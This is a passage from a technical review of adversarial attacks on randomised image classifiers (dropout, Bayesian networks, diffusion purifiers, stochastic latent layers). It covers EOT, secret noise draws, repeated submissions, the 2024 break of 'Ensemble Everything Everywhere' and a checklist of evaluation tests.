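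The last column shows that with unlimited draws, the attack lowers the margin by 1.00 per unit, exactly as much as the best attack on a noise-free classifier with the same mean gradient. In the linear case, then, gradient variance protects on average only against attackers who use too few draws. A small mean gradient protects against all attackers, however many draws they use, but it would do the same for a deterministic network.

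### Experiments with random weights, input noise and dropout

Däubener and Fischer tested their conclusions on three kinds of random network. On FashionMNIST they used small networks with random weights, trained either as Bayesian networks or as "infinite mixtures", which use a different training objective. They also trained networks with noise on the input pixels. On CIFAR-10 they used WideResNet-28-10 networks with dropout switched on at prediction time. None of these has a layer that predicts a mean and a variance for each image.

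Most of the attacks took a single gradient step. For the table, the attacker averaged over 100 draws, with an L2 limit of 1.5 on FashionMNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 100 draws | Robust accuracy, 1 prediction draw | Robust accuracy, 100 prediction draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, Bayesian | 85.21% | 35.76% | 36.50% |
| FashionMNIST, infinite mixture | 85.72% | 44.67% | 47.96% |
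| FashionMNIST, input noise, variance 0.05 | 88.63% | 36.15% | 35.91% |
| FashionMNIST, input noise, variance 0.1 | 88.27% | 40.63% | 39.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% dropout | 92.74% | 42.64% | 42.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% dropout | 93.69% | 47.18% | 47.02% |

Drawing more samples at prediction time made little difference, as the theory implies. The infinite mixture gained 3.3 points, but its clean accuracy, which was 79.15% with one draw, rose by twice as much.

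In each pair of networks, the one with the more variable predictions was more robust. The Bayesian network and the infinite mixture have mean gradients of similar length. Judging by the published averages, the random part of the gradient was about 1.7 times as long as the mean for the Bayesian network and about 5.3 times as long for the infinite mixture. Part of the infinite mixture's advantage came from its softmax, which was often so confident that the gradient vanished. Attacking the scores before the softmax worked better against the infinite mixture but did not help against the Bayesian network. For the dropout networks, the gradient's variation was too small to show at four decimal places. The mean gradient was 16% shorter with 60% dropout, which could explain the difference in robustness without any misdirection.

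The supplement repeats some tests with 100-step PGD. Accuracy was lower overall, but taking more random samples still strengthened the attack, and the more variable networks still performed better.

In the experiment closest to a stochastic latent layer, Däubener and Fischer took a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and made only its last layer random. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Accuracy was still falling at ten draws, so an evaluation using one draw would have overstated robustness by at least four points.

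### Noise that the network has learned to ignore

Random sampling misdirects gradient attacks only when it adds a lot of noise, and many random defences don't add enough. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied EOT to random classifiers in 2018, and it became the usual attack on them. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, this time without it. With more steps or smaller ones, plain PGD still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. It broke one of the five, Dhillon and colleagues' activation pruning, in 500 steps with a single draw each. Because every step uses a new draw, a long attack averages over the noise even without EOT.

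EOT helped against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, using a budget of 1,000 gradients. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

Gao and colleagues also found that random defences weaken as the classifier learns to cope with the noise. One defence applies several random transformations to each image. After fine-tuning on transformed images, the classifier regained its clean accuracy, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. They proved the same trade-off for a simple two-class problem, where a majority vote over many random draws restores the original classifier and its original robustness.

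Stochastic latent layers train with their noise from the start, so they should get little protection of this kind. That fits Addepalli and colleagues' finding that EOT was no stronger than plain PGD against FLSS. PNI and WCA-Net also train with noise, yet both lost accuracy under EOT, so each design needs its own test.

### What a secret draw is worth

An attacker who knows the random draw can follow the exact gradient. In the earlier example, this lowers a single-draw classifier's margin by 3.16 per unit of attack length, while an attacker who doesn't know the draw can lower it by at most 1.00.

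The clearest measurements of this effect come from diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image, remove it in many small steps with a diffusion model, and pass the result to a classifier. They contain far more randomness than a single latent layer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports attacks on one purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% with EOT. When the attack and the prediction used the same fixed noise, accuracy fell to 23.7%. When the attack used one fixed draw and the prediction used another, accuracy was 77.4%. The average cosine similarity was 0.08 between perturbations built for two different draws, and 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and one built for the draw used for prediction.

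*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested purifiers against attackers who knew some or all of the random draws. One purifier used randomness both when adding noise to the image and when removing it. It stayed fairly robust when the attacker knew only the draws from the first phase, but lost most of its robustness when the attacker also knew those from the second. Another purifier, which used randomness only when adding noise, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew those draws.

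Defenders can object that a real attacker usually doesn't know the random draw. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging a random defence by its average prediction, which is deterministic, and for using enough draws to approximate that average before declaring an attack successful. This standard is fair for a classifier that averages over many samples, but a classifier that uses a single sample doesn't output its average prediction.

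Knowing the noise gives an attacker little advantage when each prediction uses enough draws. In the example, averaging over 100 draws reduces the advantage of knowing them from 3.16 against 1.00 to 1.04 against 1.00. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. PGD was about equally effective against fixed and fresh noise once the classifier voted over five or more noisy copies.

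Their result for a diffusion purifier was more favourable than Yuezhang and Wei's. The purifier kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with fresh noise, and they concluded that most of its robustness did not come from randomness. Their attack was probably too weak to support this conclusion. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, later found errors in the gradients of several attacks on such purifiers, and correcting these errors made accuracy fall much further.

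### Repeated attempts

Misdirecting the gradient lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a classifier that uses random sampling labels an attacked image correctly with probability p, it labels the image correctly on all N independent attempts with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.9, this probability falls to 35% after ten attempts. Resubmitting the image to a deterministic classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier gives the same answer every time.

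Robust accuracy, as usually measured, does not distinguish a classifier that is always right on half of the attacked images and always wrong on the rest from one that is right half the time on every image. Both would score 50% on a single attempt per image. If the classifier had to be right on all ten of ten attempts, the first would still score 50% and the second about 0.1%.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect with an attacker who repeatedly submitted the same CIFAR-10 test image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and grouped the results into votes. For every vote size they tried, including 100, randomised smoothing with fresh noise became less accurate than the version with fixed noise as the number of attempts grew.

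Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a diffusion purifier using 256 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 17.19% when a single error in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, and 39.45% when the classifier took a majority vote over the ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned in *DiffHammer* that testing an adversarial image only once underestimates the risk from resubmission. Resubmission is easier for a spammer, who can usually keep sending messages, than for someone attacking a login system that can lock users out after ten failures.

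*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) makes a theoretical case for randomness by treating the problem as a zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker. It argues that no deterministic classifier is the most robust against every possible attack, and that a randomised one can do better. Randomness helps in this game because the attacker has to commit to an image before the classifier makes its random choice, so unlimited retries take away much of the advantage.

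Misdirection is therefore useful where each attempt takes a lot of resources and the random draw stays secret. It doesn't make adversarial images rarer, and it shouldn't count as robustness in a comparison with adversarial training.

### How researchers broke "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

The 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" is a good example of how to test a random classifier, although the defence has no stochastic latent layer. The defence makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and a separate linear classifier predicts a label from each of several internal layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It rescales the scores by the highest value for each layer and then for each class, and uses the third-highest rescaled score for each class.

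Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Holding the noise fixed made it much smoother, while averaging over noise draws removed most of the large spikes but left small ones.

They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial images known to exist. They retrained the last layer so that every test image had a nearby image with a different label. A sound attack should always find one, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

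They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more draws, a margin loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
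| Best of this attack and a separate AutoPGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

In the transfer step, the researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier version and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, and adding EOT lowered it by another five. If they had used only EOT, they might have blamed the noise for the whole problem and missed the larger obstacle, CrossMax. Taking more random draws strengthened the attack up to about 100 per step.

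The attack in the first version of this evaluation measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change reached ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. In the corrected evaluation, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

### Tests for a stochastic latent layer

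A claim that a stochastic latent layer makes a classifier robust should pass these tests:

- Increase the number of draws per attack step until accuracy stops falling, and also run plain PGD with the same total number of gradients. If accuracy drops well below the original result, noisy gradients were holding the attack back.
- Average the gradient over slightly altered images as well as over draws. This detects a rough loss surface, which EOT alone can miss, as it did for PNI.
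- Attack with a margin loss as well as cross-entropy. A large difference suggests that overconfident predictions have flattened the loss. With a classifier that can reject images, it may instead mean that cross-entropy was scattering the votes.
- Switch the noise off, build adversarial images on the deterministic network, and show them to the sampling one. If they work better than the direct attack, the direct attack was missing adversarial images. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) already used this kind of attack alongside EOT.
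- Use the same known draws for the attack and the prediction. A sharp fall in accuracy means that the defence depends on keeping its draws secret.
- Replace a vote or an unusual combining rule with average probabilities, attack that version and transfer the images back. This detects an output stage that blocks gradients, as CARSO's may do.
- Classify each final image many times with fresh noise, and do the same for the clean image. Report how often the classifier is right every time and how often it is right in most attempts. This separates lucky draws from reliable results. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful only if it fools the random model most of the time.
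- Run the attack on a version of the network with planted adversarial images, and measure the final perturbations with separate code. Missed images expose a weak attack, and the measurements expose one that breaks the limit.
- Train the same network without noise, keeping the adversarial training and every loss term that still applies. If it is just as robust, the random layer is not the source of the robustness. The published FLSS experiments lack this comparison.
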